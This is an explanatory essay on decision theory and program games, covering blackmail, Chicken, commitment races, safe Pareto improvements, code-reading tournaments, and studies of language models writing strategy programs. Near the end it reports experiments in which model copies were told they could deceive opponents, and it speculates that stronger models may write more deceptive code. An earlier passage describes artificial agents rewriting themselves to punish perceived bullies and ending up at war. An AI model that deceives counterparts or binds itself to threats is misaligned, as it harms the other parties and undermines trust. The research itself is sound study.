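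One reply is that if the threatener is infallible, it is logically impossible for refusing to ruin you, because no refuser ever receives a threat. Schwarz answers that he had a fallible threatener in mind. He accepts that selfish functional agents often do better than selfish causal agents on average across a population, but he doubts that this is the right test. He would compare how the theories do across many decision problems, no matter how the agents came to face them. By that standard the payer does better, because she loses $1 while the refuser is ruined. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

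Another commenter objected that functional decision theory does recommend paying if the threatener is fallible and the demand is small enough. This is correct, so Schwarz's case requires a threatener who almost never threatens people who would refuse. If ruin costs $100,000 and the demand is $1, an agent following the theory refuses only if fewer than one refuser in 100,000 would receive the threat. Schwarz replied that such a reliable threatener is still possible, and that the theory would still recommend accepting ruin to save $1.

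A more unusual defence, which a commenter quoted to Schwarz, is that you may not be the real target. The threatener has to imagine you receiving the threat to predict your response, and you could be the person she is imagining. If you refuse, you are probably the imagined one, because she wouldn't have threatened a real refuser. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence has some force if the threatener predicts by running a copy of you detailed enough to have the same thoughts, but much less if she predicts from a proof about your program, because that doesn't involve running a copy.

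MacAskill rests his case against functional decision theory on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know for certain what each option would bring, you should take the best one. His example involves two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your algorithm returned "left", she would almost certainly have predicted it and put no bomb there. The countess violates the same principle if she refuses while certain that the baron will reveal the affair.

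Abram Demski, a proponent of updateless decision theory, replied in the comments that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a specified way for agents to end up in it. He argued that we should then judge policies by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. In the countess's case, r and a supply the construction. With r at 0 and a at 100 per cent, no refuser holds a letter. With other values some do, and the inequality above gives the average cost of each policy.

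MacAskill objects that judging by earlier beliefs can mean ignoring what you have learned. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by your earlier beliefs, avocado is still the right choice. Demski answers that those beliefs evaluate whole policies, and that the best policy is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. A policy can therefore use evidence, but the baron's letter is different because whether he sends it depends on the policy itself.

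This answers the sandwich case, but it doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs. The two sides are evaluating different things. MacAskill suggests assessing acts and dispositions separately, so that refusing can be the wrong act even if it comes from the right disposition. On that view, much of the disagreement is about the word "rational". The same issue comes up in a 2026 exchange between Elias Schmied and one of his readers, who compares the conflict to the familiar one between judging single acts and judging rules. Schmied insists that the refusal itself is correct, though he thinks its defenders haven't properly explained why. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers another way to justify such choices, as something like cooperation with one's past self.

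There is a practical difference, though, for a player that reconsiders. If the countess means to refuse but will always take the best available act once a letter arrives, she will pay, and a baron who reads her program will see this. MacAskill's separation helps her only if her disposition to refuse stops her from acting on her judgement that refusing is wrong.

Schwarz proposes to achieve this by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent who is vengeful or proud enough refuses because she would hate to give in. With Armstrong's payoffs, the humiliation of paying would have to count for more than 90, so that she would lose more by paying than the 100 she loses by refusing. A baron who models her then makes no threat, and she can keep her decision theory. A commenter objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. Pride also gives her no better protection from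 barons who threaten regardless. They still expose her, and measured in her original payoffs, pride is worth having only if r is below the same limit as before.

### Why a threatener would stop modelling its target

If the countess could tell the barons apart, she could do better than either fixed policy by refusing those who threaten only payers and paying those who threaten regardless. If she and the barons always read each other correctly, this would cost her 10r on average, compared with 10 for always paying and 100r for always refusing.

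But this policy rewards barons for ignoring her policy. Here are the payoffs if both players read each other correctly, with the baron's first:

| | Countess always refuses | Countess pays only barons who threaten regardless | Countess always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens only if she would pay him | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| Baron threatens regardless | −100, −100 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |

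In the middle column, the baron gains 10 by making his decision independent of the countess's policy, as long as she can see that he has done so. Refusing protects her only if he wouldn't threaten her when he expected her to refuse. If he threatens her regardless, she loses 100 by refusing and prevents nothing, so a countess who looks for the best reply to his program pays.

The commenter FAWS anticipated this under Armstrong's post and proposed an exception. The countess should pay only those who would threaten even a committed refuser and who had not been deliberately modified to do so. A baron who rewrites himself to exploit her policy then gets nothing. To apply the exception, she needs to know both what his program does and how it came to be written, and she may not be able to learn its origin from the code alone.

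Threatening regardless is also risky for the baron because some countesses never look at his program. He loses 100 against a countess who always refuses, which he could have avoided by reading her policy, and he gets 10 from one who always pays whether he reads her policy or not. If he can't tell these two kinds and the countesses who would adapt to his policy apart before he commits himself, threatening regardless is better for him only if those who would adapt outnumber the unconditional refusers by more than ten to one.

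## What happens when players compete to commit first or to out-compute each other?

A baron threatens a countess regardless of how she will respond, and she always refuses. Each wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, both lose 100.

Game theorists study this conflict with a game called Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs here are the ones that illustrated correlated equilibrium earlier, with swerving as yielding and Row's payoff first:

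| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who is certain whether the other will swerve or go straight does better to do the opposite. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Each then averages 14/3 (about 4.67), and they crash one time in nine.

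Now let the drivers submit programs:

```
def committer(their_program):
    return "straight"

def reader(their_program):
    return best_reply(predict(their_program))
```

A reader that meets a committer swerves. Two readers can't both reply to a choice that the other has already settled, so suppose that they fall back on the third equilibrium:

| | Column submits the reader | Column submits the committer |
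|---|---|---|
| Row submits the reader | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| Row submits the committer | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

When a program that reads its opponent's code meets one that commits to a move, the reader gets the lower payoff despite having more information. But choosing which program to submit is another game of Chicken, because committing is better against a reader and reading is better against a committer. Row should commit if the probability that Column has submitted a reader is above 6/13, or about 46 per cent. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each commits with probability 7/13. They crash in about 31 per cent of games and get an average payoff of 3.23 each, so the ability to commit makes both of them worse off. Neither would give it up alone, since a player known to be a reader gets only 2.

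### The better predictor gets less

A player can have the advantage of committing first without committing to anything, by being unable to predict the other player. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a person, and the other is an agent that can simulate him completely. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

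Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's position to an "epistemic high ground", although he knows far less than the agent. He only needs to be right that the agent will predict him and adapt. If he meets another person with the same idea, both write 9 and get nothing.

The same trouble arises in a version of Newcomb's problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, which Slepnev presented in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The predictor has little computing time but can prove things about the agent's code. The agent has enough computing time to run the predictor from start to finish:

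```
def strong_agent():
    forecast = predictor()    # 1 = box 2 alone, 2 = both boxes
    return best_reply(forecast)
```

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more after either forecast, so `best_reply` always returns 2, meaning both boxes. The predictor can prove this without knowing its own forecast, so it leaves box 2 empty and the agent gets $1,000. If an agent were too weak to run the predictor and knew only that the forecast would match its choice, it would take box 2 alone and get $1,000,000.

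The forecast still depends on the strong agent's algorithm, but the agent calculates the forecast and then chooses as if the forecast were independent of its choice. The agent influences the predictor through what its algorithm returns, so an algorithm that takes both boxes after every forecast can only lead the predictor to forecast that the agent will take both.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows with two formal versions that computing power isn't the whole explanation. Both use two proof systems, Peano Arithmetic and ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory), and ZFC can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. In both versions, the agent first searches for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then repeats the search for $1,000,000, $1,000 and finally $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

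Suppose the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length, while the predictor searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic. The agent can prove that the predictor's forecast will be correct, so it finds a proof that taking only box 2 leads to $1,000,000, takes that box and gets the money.

If the two proof systems are exchanged, the agent can run the predictor to confirm its forecast. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take only box 2, the agent would prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, the top outcome on its list. If the predictor forecast both boxes, the agent could prove that taking both yields $1,000, and could prove nothing better. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor proves this and leaves box 2 empty.

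In this second version, the agent's axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent can't trust a forecast it hasn't computed. A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes may then be right, but still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking box 2 alone would yield nothing and can't prove that it would yield a million.

The problem may be unfair. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a question on the same forum, points out that the predictor can forecast only sufficiently simple algorithms, so the result seems to depend on more than the agent's policy. In one reply's hypothetical, the predictor faces a long series of such problems and learns from the earlier ones. It would eventually forecast any stable policy correctly, however the code was written, so only the policy would matter. The questioner was less troubled that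 better prediction can hurt, because "that's just life when interacting with other agents".

### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

The strong agent could run the predictor and ignore the answer. To do so, it has to decide to ignore the answer before the answer affects its choice, but by then it must also know enough to see why ignoring it is a good idea.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds an agent of this kind from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs its inductor to stage n, but at a much earlier stage f(n), such as log n, it chooses a policy for using what it learns later. The predictor runs to a stage g(n), which also comes before n.

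If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can follow the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent makes that choice before it knows the forecast, and it expects more money from a policy of taking only box 2. It adopts that policy and gets the million. If the predictor fills box 2 whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only box 2, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time and earn almost $50 more on average.

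Demski nevertheless calls the method "a dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. An agent that chooses its policy too early has beliefs too crude to recognise a good one, and an agent that chooses too late already knows the forecast. Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), could decide how the agent should choose at stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also leave the decision to a stage that knows less. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent could know which information to avoid only if it had already thought about that information or happened to start with the right beliefs.

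When two such agents meet, each one's f matters to the other. Demski expects the results to shift dramatically if the agents' values differ, but doesn't work out how. In a game like Chicken, each agent wants to settle its policy early enough for the other to take it into account, so each has a reason to choose with less information than the other.

### Committing before thinking

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the incentive to commit first among agents he calls consequentialists, meaning agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is worth more. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins,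 because the other will then swerve.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning of the other agent's commitment, rather than earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about others as it thinks, and when it chooses, it gives way to any commitment it has learned about by then. Learning can therefore put it at a disadvantage. If a driver studies the opponent before deciding and discovers that the opponent's steering wheel is missing, the driver settles for 2 and the opponent gets 7.

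Agents would benefit if they could all agree to wait and learn more before committing. But each gains by committing earlier than the rest, so they may commit before they understand what they are committing to. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

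The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable standards. The first maximises the product of the players' gains, and the second gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have got. If Row and Column have $100 to divide and Column has no use for more than $50, the Nash solution gives them $50 each, because no other division has a larger product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player two thirds of its maximum, which is $66.67 for Row and $33.33 for Column. If each player has committed to the standard that favours it, their claims total $116.67, which is more than the $100 available, and each regards the other as the bully.

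Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have done the thinking that would let them see it. He also argues that the rarity of ruinous threats and fights over them among people is little reassurance, because people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an agent can bind itself by changing its code. As an example, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes his claims as "weakly held".

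*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), advised players not to simulate each other until they had made their own commitments. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now makes a smaller claim than the title does: if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal may keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. Avoiding simulation doesn't by itself help in Chicken, because two drivers who both commit to driving straight without looking will still crash.

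### Does any commitment come first?

In the discussion under *The Blackmail Equation*, Nesov argued that there is no "first" in precommitting. This was a reply to a commenter who said that whoever precommits first wins, since the countess gains nothing by binding herself to refuse after the baron has bound himself to reveal the affair. Nesov's reason was that an agent's code already fixes what it would do in every situation, and that this fact is the same whether one considers it now or ten years earlier. The agent can discover this fact about itself or tell others about it, but can't bring it about at a particular moment.

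FAWS thought this stretched the meaning of the word. Someone who adopts a resolution at half past ten will act on it at eleven, but would not have acted on it at ten. They eventually agreed that the algorithm a person follows at ten and the one they follow at eleven are separate facts, and that neither changes. FAWS thought "first" could still mean that one side makes the other learn of its commitment before the other commits.

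On Nesov's view, a commitment is also a computation that affects the world only through those who respond to it, and they can defeat it by refusing to let it influence them. Removing the steering wheel wins the game only if the other driver responds by swerving. Committing first therefore doesn't guarantee a win, but the conflict remains. A driver who ignores the missing wheel and goes straight gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get by swerving, and two programs that commit to going straight crash no matter when each was written.

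Order can also be defined by which decisions can take which others into account, rather than by time. Suppose Row and Column submit programs, and a coin toss then selects one of two games. If it lands heads, the programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If it lands tails, they see each other's code and divide 20 points. Row's program makes a demand, and if Column's program rejects it, both players get nothing.

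Only one of the games takes place, so neither comes before the other in time. But after tails, Row's program can work out what Column's program would have done in the dilemma after heads. Suppose Row's program cooperates after heads, and after tails demands 10 points if Column's program would have cooperated and 13 if it would have defected. If Column's program accepts either demand, Column does better by submitting a program that cooperates, which averages (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, than one that defects, which averages (5 + 7)/2 = 6. The division comes strategically after the dilemma because play in the division can depend on play in the dilemma. If the programs could see each other's code in both games, each game could depend on the other, and the strategic order would be circular.

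Being strategically last helps Row's program here but hurts the reader in Chicken. The reader always makes the best reply to what it finds, so the other player can exploit it by committing. Row's program instead follows a rule that leaves Column worse off if Column defects.

### Programs that reply by a rule

A driver can use a rule of this sort in Chicken:

```
def conditional_driver(their_program):
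    if will_swerve(their_program):
        return "swerve"
    return "straight"
```

Against this program, Column gets 6 with a program that swerves and 0 with a committer. If Column can see Row's program before choosing its own, it will therefore submit one that swerves. But if Column submits a committer regardless of Row's program, the conditional driver gets 0, while a reader would have got 2.

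Suppose a share c of opponents submit committers regardless of Row's program, and the rest choose the best reply to it. A reader gets 2 against all of them, because those who adapt to a reader also submit committers. The conditional driver averages 6(1 − c), so it does better than the reader as long as c is below two thirds. Like the countess's policy of refusing, the conditional driver works only on players whose choice depends on it.

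Players can also use their programs to make a conflict less damaging without first agreeing on who should win it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been, however the original conflict would have turned out, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome was.

Suppose that the vandal and the car's owner leave their bargaining to programs. The owner puts a worthless clay pot beside the car and instructs her program to treat a threat to the pot exactly as it would treat a threat to the window. The vandal's program then threatens the pot, which would cost him 1 to smash, the same as the window. The vandal's payoff comes first:

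| | He threatens the window | He threatens the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Her program pays | 6, −6 | 6, −6 |
| Her program refuses and he carries out the threat | −1, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Her program refuses and he backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Nobody does worse in any row, and the owner saves 9 in one of them. If her program pays 60 per cent of the time and the vandal always carries out his threats, her average loss falls from 7.2 to 3.6, while his average payoff stays at 3.2.

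The improvement depends on the owner's program paying as readily when the vandal threatens the pot as when he threatens the window. She would prefer it to pay less readily for the pot, which is worthless, but a vandal whose program can read that instruction will go back to threatening the window. Smashing the pot must also cost him as much as smashing the window, because otherwise he might make more threats. So far he has no reason to switch targets, but she could give him one by having her program pay 61 per cent of the time when he threatens the pot. He would then average 3.27, and she would lose 3.66, still about half of what she loses to window threats.

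Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024) extended the idea to players that maximise expected payoffs and submit programs able to renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, renegotiation guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. In this game of Chicken, that payoff is 2. For example, two programs that would otherwise crash could swerve together a third of the time, which gives each of them 2 on average. If they swerved together every time, each would get 6, but then a driver facing a committer would have no reason to yield, because it would get 6 by standing firm and only 2 by yielding.

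Even a guarantee of 2 can change which programs the players submit. In the game between readers and committers, a committer would now get 7 against a reader and 2 against another committer, so it would never do worse than a reader. Both players might then commit and get 2 each, down from an average of 3.23. The change is safe if the programs otherwise behave as before, but making crashes less harmful can make players more willing to commit. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

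### Whose idea of fairness?

The conditional driver aims at 6 each, an obvious target in a symmetrical game. With the $100, Row's program could aim at $66.67 for Row and Column's at $50 for each, and each program could punish any other split. Reading each other's code would show the players why they can't agree, but it wouldn't give either a reason to change its target. Safe Pareto improvements don't settle this either, because they make a breakdown less harmful but the players may disagree about how to divide that gain.

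A player can limit the damage by refusing a demand it considers unfair just often enough to make the demand unprofitable. Suppose Row demands $66.67 and Column, which thinks $50 is fair, accepts 74 per cent of the time. Row then averages $49.33, slightly less than the $50 it could have had by asking for that. If Row sticks to its demand anyway, the deal fails 26 per cent of the time instead of always, and Column averages $24.67 instead of nothing. The further Row's demand is above $50, the more often Column has to refuse. If Row demanded $90, Column would have to refuse more than 44 per cent of the time.

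## Do existing agents respond to each other's algorithms?

Researchers have mostly studied FairBot and DUPOC through proofs. But programmers have also held tournaments in which working programs read each other's code, and since 2025 researchers have had language models write such programs. In each case, we can ask whether the agents responded to the other player's actions, its policy or its code.

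### Tournaments of human-written programs

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a contest held on LessWrong with 21 entries. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Every pair of programs played once. The top three programs, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was biased towards defecting.

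Luck played a large part in this result. Three of the entries simply cooperated with everyone, yet they scored 24, 28 and 26. One participant then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The three cooperators ended up within 0.06 points of each other, and the order at the top changed:

| Program's author | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
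| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | waited nine seconds, then defected, except against the three cooperators |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | defected in every game of the original run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | acted at random, mostly defecting |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | simulated its opponent |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | cooperated half the time, at random |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | cooperated half the time, at random |

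Quinn's nine-second wait was aimed at programs that simulate their opponents. A program that ran Quinn's twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 points instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The wait didn't raise Quinn's own score, but only the highest score won the prize, so lowering a rival's score could help Quinn win. The entrants' incentives therefore differed slightly from those in the payoff matrix.

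selbram's program looks like a plain defector in the results, but it was written to simulate its opponent and copy the answer, after a check on how well the opponent could reproduce its own code. selbram had expected more opponents of the same kind and more mutual cooperation. Another participant looked at the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would have cooperated with any program that always defects. One of them searched its opponent's code for words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", a term for a program that prints its own text. It would also have cooperated with a bare defector, because that code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". This program did respond to code, but the words it looked for said nothing about what its opponent would do.

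Other entries failed for simpler reasons. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another cooperated with a defector and defected against its own copy, which its author had noticed before submitting it.

The random programs did well partly because simulation predicts them poorly. A random program may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. An occasional defector can gain against grounded FairBot in the same way if ε is too large. The best reply to a player that ignores you is to defect, and some participants wrote afterwards that they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much of it. BloodyShrimp reported that no opponent playing without randomness had defected while his program cooperated, so simulation did protect it from exploitation by those opponents.

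A program that simulated its opponents won a later tournament, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, held on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of up to 240 characters. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 games in a row, so programs could respond to past moves as well as to code. Each program also received its opponent's ID number and a function that could run any code. The organiser received 62 entries, excluded 8 before the start and removed another 12 for errors or invalid output.

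If all 42 remaining programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84, and if all had always defected, each would have scored 42. Only the winner, by a user named Multicore, beat 84, with a score of 85. Second and third place scored 80 and 76. Tit for Tat came tenth with 66, a program that always defected scored 57, and one that always cooperated came last with 42.

Multicore's program simulated what its opponent would do in the current game, and in the next two if Multicore's program defected twice in a row. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", it played Tit for Tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with programs that were willing to cooperate but punished defection, and exploited those that would have cooperated regardless. PrudentBot makes a similar distinction by checking how its opponent treats a defector. Both programs respond to the opponent's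 policy. Multicore's program used the opponent's code only to run it.

Running an opponent reveals its policy only if the opponent can't detect the simulation. Some entries tried to detect it by checking the name of the function that was running them. Multicore fitted a replacement for the organiser's function into the 240 characters, and these checks didn't recognise it.

Text and labels still mattered below first place. Programs with prepared responses to particular opponents took the next three places in a ranking based on 100 reruns. Filan, who came third in the tournament itself, recalls that many entrants looked for a piece of text that on its own would mean "I will cooperate with you". Several other entries cooperated only with certain ID numbers, and four of these favoured Multicore, who denied having arranged it. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same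 order without the points from such helpers. One entrant explained that users could bet on the outcome, so helping a strong program and betting on it was an easier way to profit than trying to win.

### Language models that read and write programs

A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can produce text, including code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether such models can tell from a program's code what it will do. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the public Axelrod library. The model has to predict whether a program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In the hardest version, random strings replace every name in the code, so that a variable name such as `forgiveness` can't hint at the program's behavior.

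The researchers tested twelve models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and its Mini and Nano versions, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Kimi K2, Mistral Small, and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. Here are some of their accuracies:

| Model and method | Original names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
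| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering at once | 68.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they must have followed the logic of the code to a large extent. Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering immediately, lost almost 19 points. Programs that act at random were harder to classify than the rest, as they had been for the human entrants' simulations. A score near 88 per cent is less impressive given that always choosing the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time.

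A more serious limit is that SPARC's questions only cover how a program behaves towards an unconditional cooperator, which is a single entry in the program's policy. Tit for Tat and a program that always cooperates both get the label "cooperative", although the best replies to them differ. X and Y, the two opponents with identical records, would also get the same label. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict whether defecting against a program would give a higher payoff than cooperating.

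Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 play against itself. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. From the second stage on, each copy could read the opponent's previous program and the record of play before writing a new program, which also received the opponent's *current* code as input when it ran.

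The researchers traced what each program did with the code it received. Programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each program was a reaction to the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as independent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

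So the programs came to respond mainly to actions, while the model that wrote them kept adapting to its opponent. It is less clear whether the model was adapting to the opponent's algorithm, because it had seen both the code and the moves, and a reaction to either would look much the same to the judge. A program can model its opponent without using the opponent's algorithm. One of the more elaborate programs, written for the Coin Game, looked one move ahead by simulating its opponent's reply, but it simulated a generic greedy player instead of running the code it had received.

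The researchers also varied the instructions. Some copies had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some could use deception where it helped. Every type generally did best against the second, cooperative type. The other two took only moderate advantage of it, and the deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents.

To see which type would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in game theory. If a type makes up a share x of the population, its share changes at the rate

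```
x · (average payoff of this type − average payoff of the population)
```

In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. This evolution was calculated from the average payoffs of each pairing, and no model wrote new programs during it. The resulting mixtures of the three instructions are therefore stable against each other, but a cleverly written program could still upset them.

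Both players were also copies of Kimi K2. Two designers who learned from the same teacher may submit matching programs without reading each other's, and two copies of one model are an extreme case. Some of the players' cooperation could come from this similarity and might not occur against a different model.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini alternate between writing programs for two partners. At each turn the model read one partner's code, wrote a program for the other to go with it, and revised this program using error messages and payoffs. The finished program did not take the partner's code as input, so it depended on that code only through how the model wrote it.

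In these games both partners always received the same payoff, so neither had a reason to deceive or exploit the other. The hardest of the three simple ones has this table, with each number going to both players:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The programs immediately settled on 11 each, but reading each other's code may have had little to do with it. A model can use the payoff table to pick the action that leads to 11, on the assumption that its partner will do the same. If Column's program had played column 2, the best reply would have been row 2, and two partners who only replied to each other's programs would have stayed at 7. Results were unstable in a more complex task, where two agents on a grid had to collect food together. Performance fell in the later stages, and the method returned the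 best pair of programs it had found.

All the models in these two papers are out of date. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues were using much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help with their research. Current models would therefore probably be more accurate on SPARC. How a stronger model would play is harder to predict, since it might read its opponent's code better and also write more deceptive code.

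### When players see only part of the algorithm

Outside a tournament, players rarely see each other's full code. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and others, reduces the information to a single number. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the setup, each program observes how similar it is to its opponent and chooses its action, possibly at random, on that basis. A simple program of this kind might be:

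```
def similarity_player(similarity):
    if similarity >= 0.9:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Two copies have a similarity of 1, so both cooperate and get 3. A player who switches to a very different program that always defects will lower the similarity, and will get 1 if it falls below 0.9. But if similarity is measured by comparing the programs' texts, a player could change only the first "cooperate" to "defect". The texts would still be almost the same, so the other program would cooperate and the player who made the change would get 5. Cooperation is stable only if the similarity falls below 0.9 whenever a player changes its program's behaviour in a way that would otherwise raise its payoff.

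Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If each player can always change its program's action without changing what the opponent observes, and players don't randomise over programs, then the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means mutual defection, however much other information the players have about each other. Testing a program before the game has the same weakness, because the program's author can change what it does on any input outside the test.

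They then calculated how much information cooperation requires in a set of eight programs that includes DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1.

With full information, this program game has equilibria in which everyone cooperates, equilibria in which everyone defects, and one in which both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 games. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of these programs using replicator dynamics, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least 1/9. When they expanded the set to ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation.

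With partial information, a program receives a signal that gives a probability for each of the eight programs it might face. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if it were sure of its opponent, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. Suppose the signal gives a 60 per cent chance that DUPOC's opponent is another DUPOC and a 40 per cent chance that it is a defector. With α at 0.5, DUPOC cooperates, so a defector can exploit it and get 3, which could not happen if DUPOC had its opponent's full code. With α at 0.8, DUPOC defects, and two DUPOCs that receive this signal miss out on cooperation.

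Duclaux and colleagues varied the transparency t, the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used a behavioural signal, in which two programs are close if they act alike against most opponents, and a syntactic signal, in which two programs are close if their code has a similar structure. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With the behavioural signal and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below such thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

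More cautious programs needed more information:

| Caution α | Lowest t with full cooperation, behavioural signal | Lowest t with full cooperation, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The structure of the code was the more useful signal at α = 0.5, but the players could choose only among eight existing programs and could not write a defector that looked like a cooperator. If they could write one, a signal based on the text would probably be the first to fail.

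These results show that information can make cooperation possible, but they come from calculations about eight simple programs with a fixed rule for handling uncertainty. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the open question about proof length, so the calculations set them by convention. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

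### Prices and threats

Pricing software responds to actions when it adjusts its prices after watching a rival's. If a shop's program undercuts every competitor by $1, it does so whether a competitor calculated its price carefully or picked it at random. A competitor may still come to respond to the shop's *policy*. For example, it may stop cutting its prices after the shop has undercut it within the hour a few times. It can do this without access to the code, but it learns only about prices that somebody has actually charged. A record of past play has the same limit.

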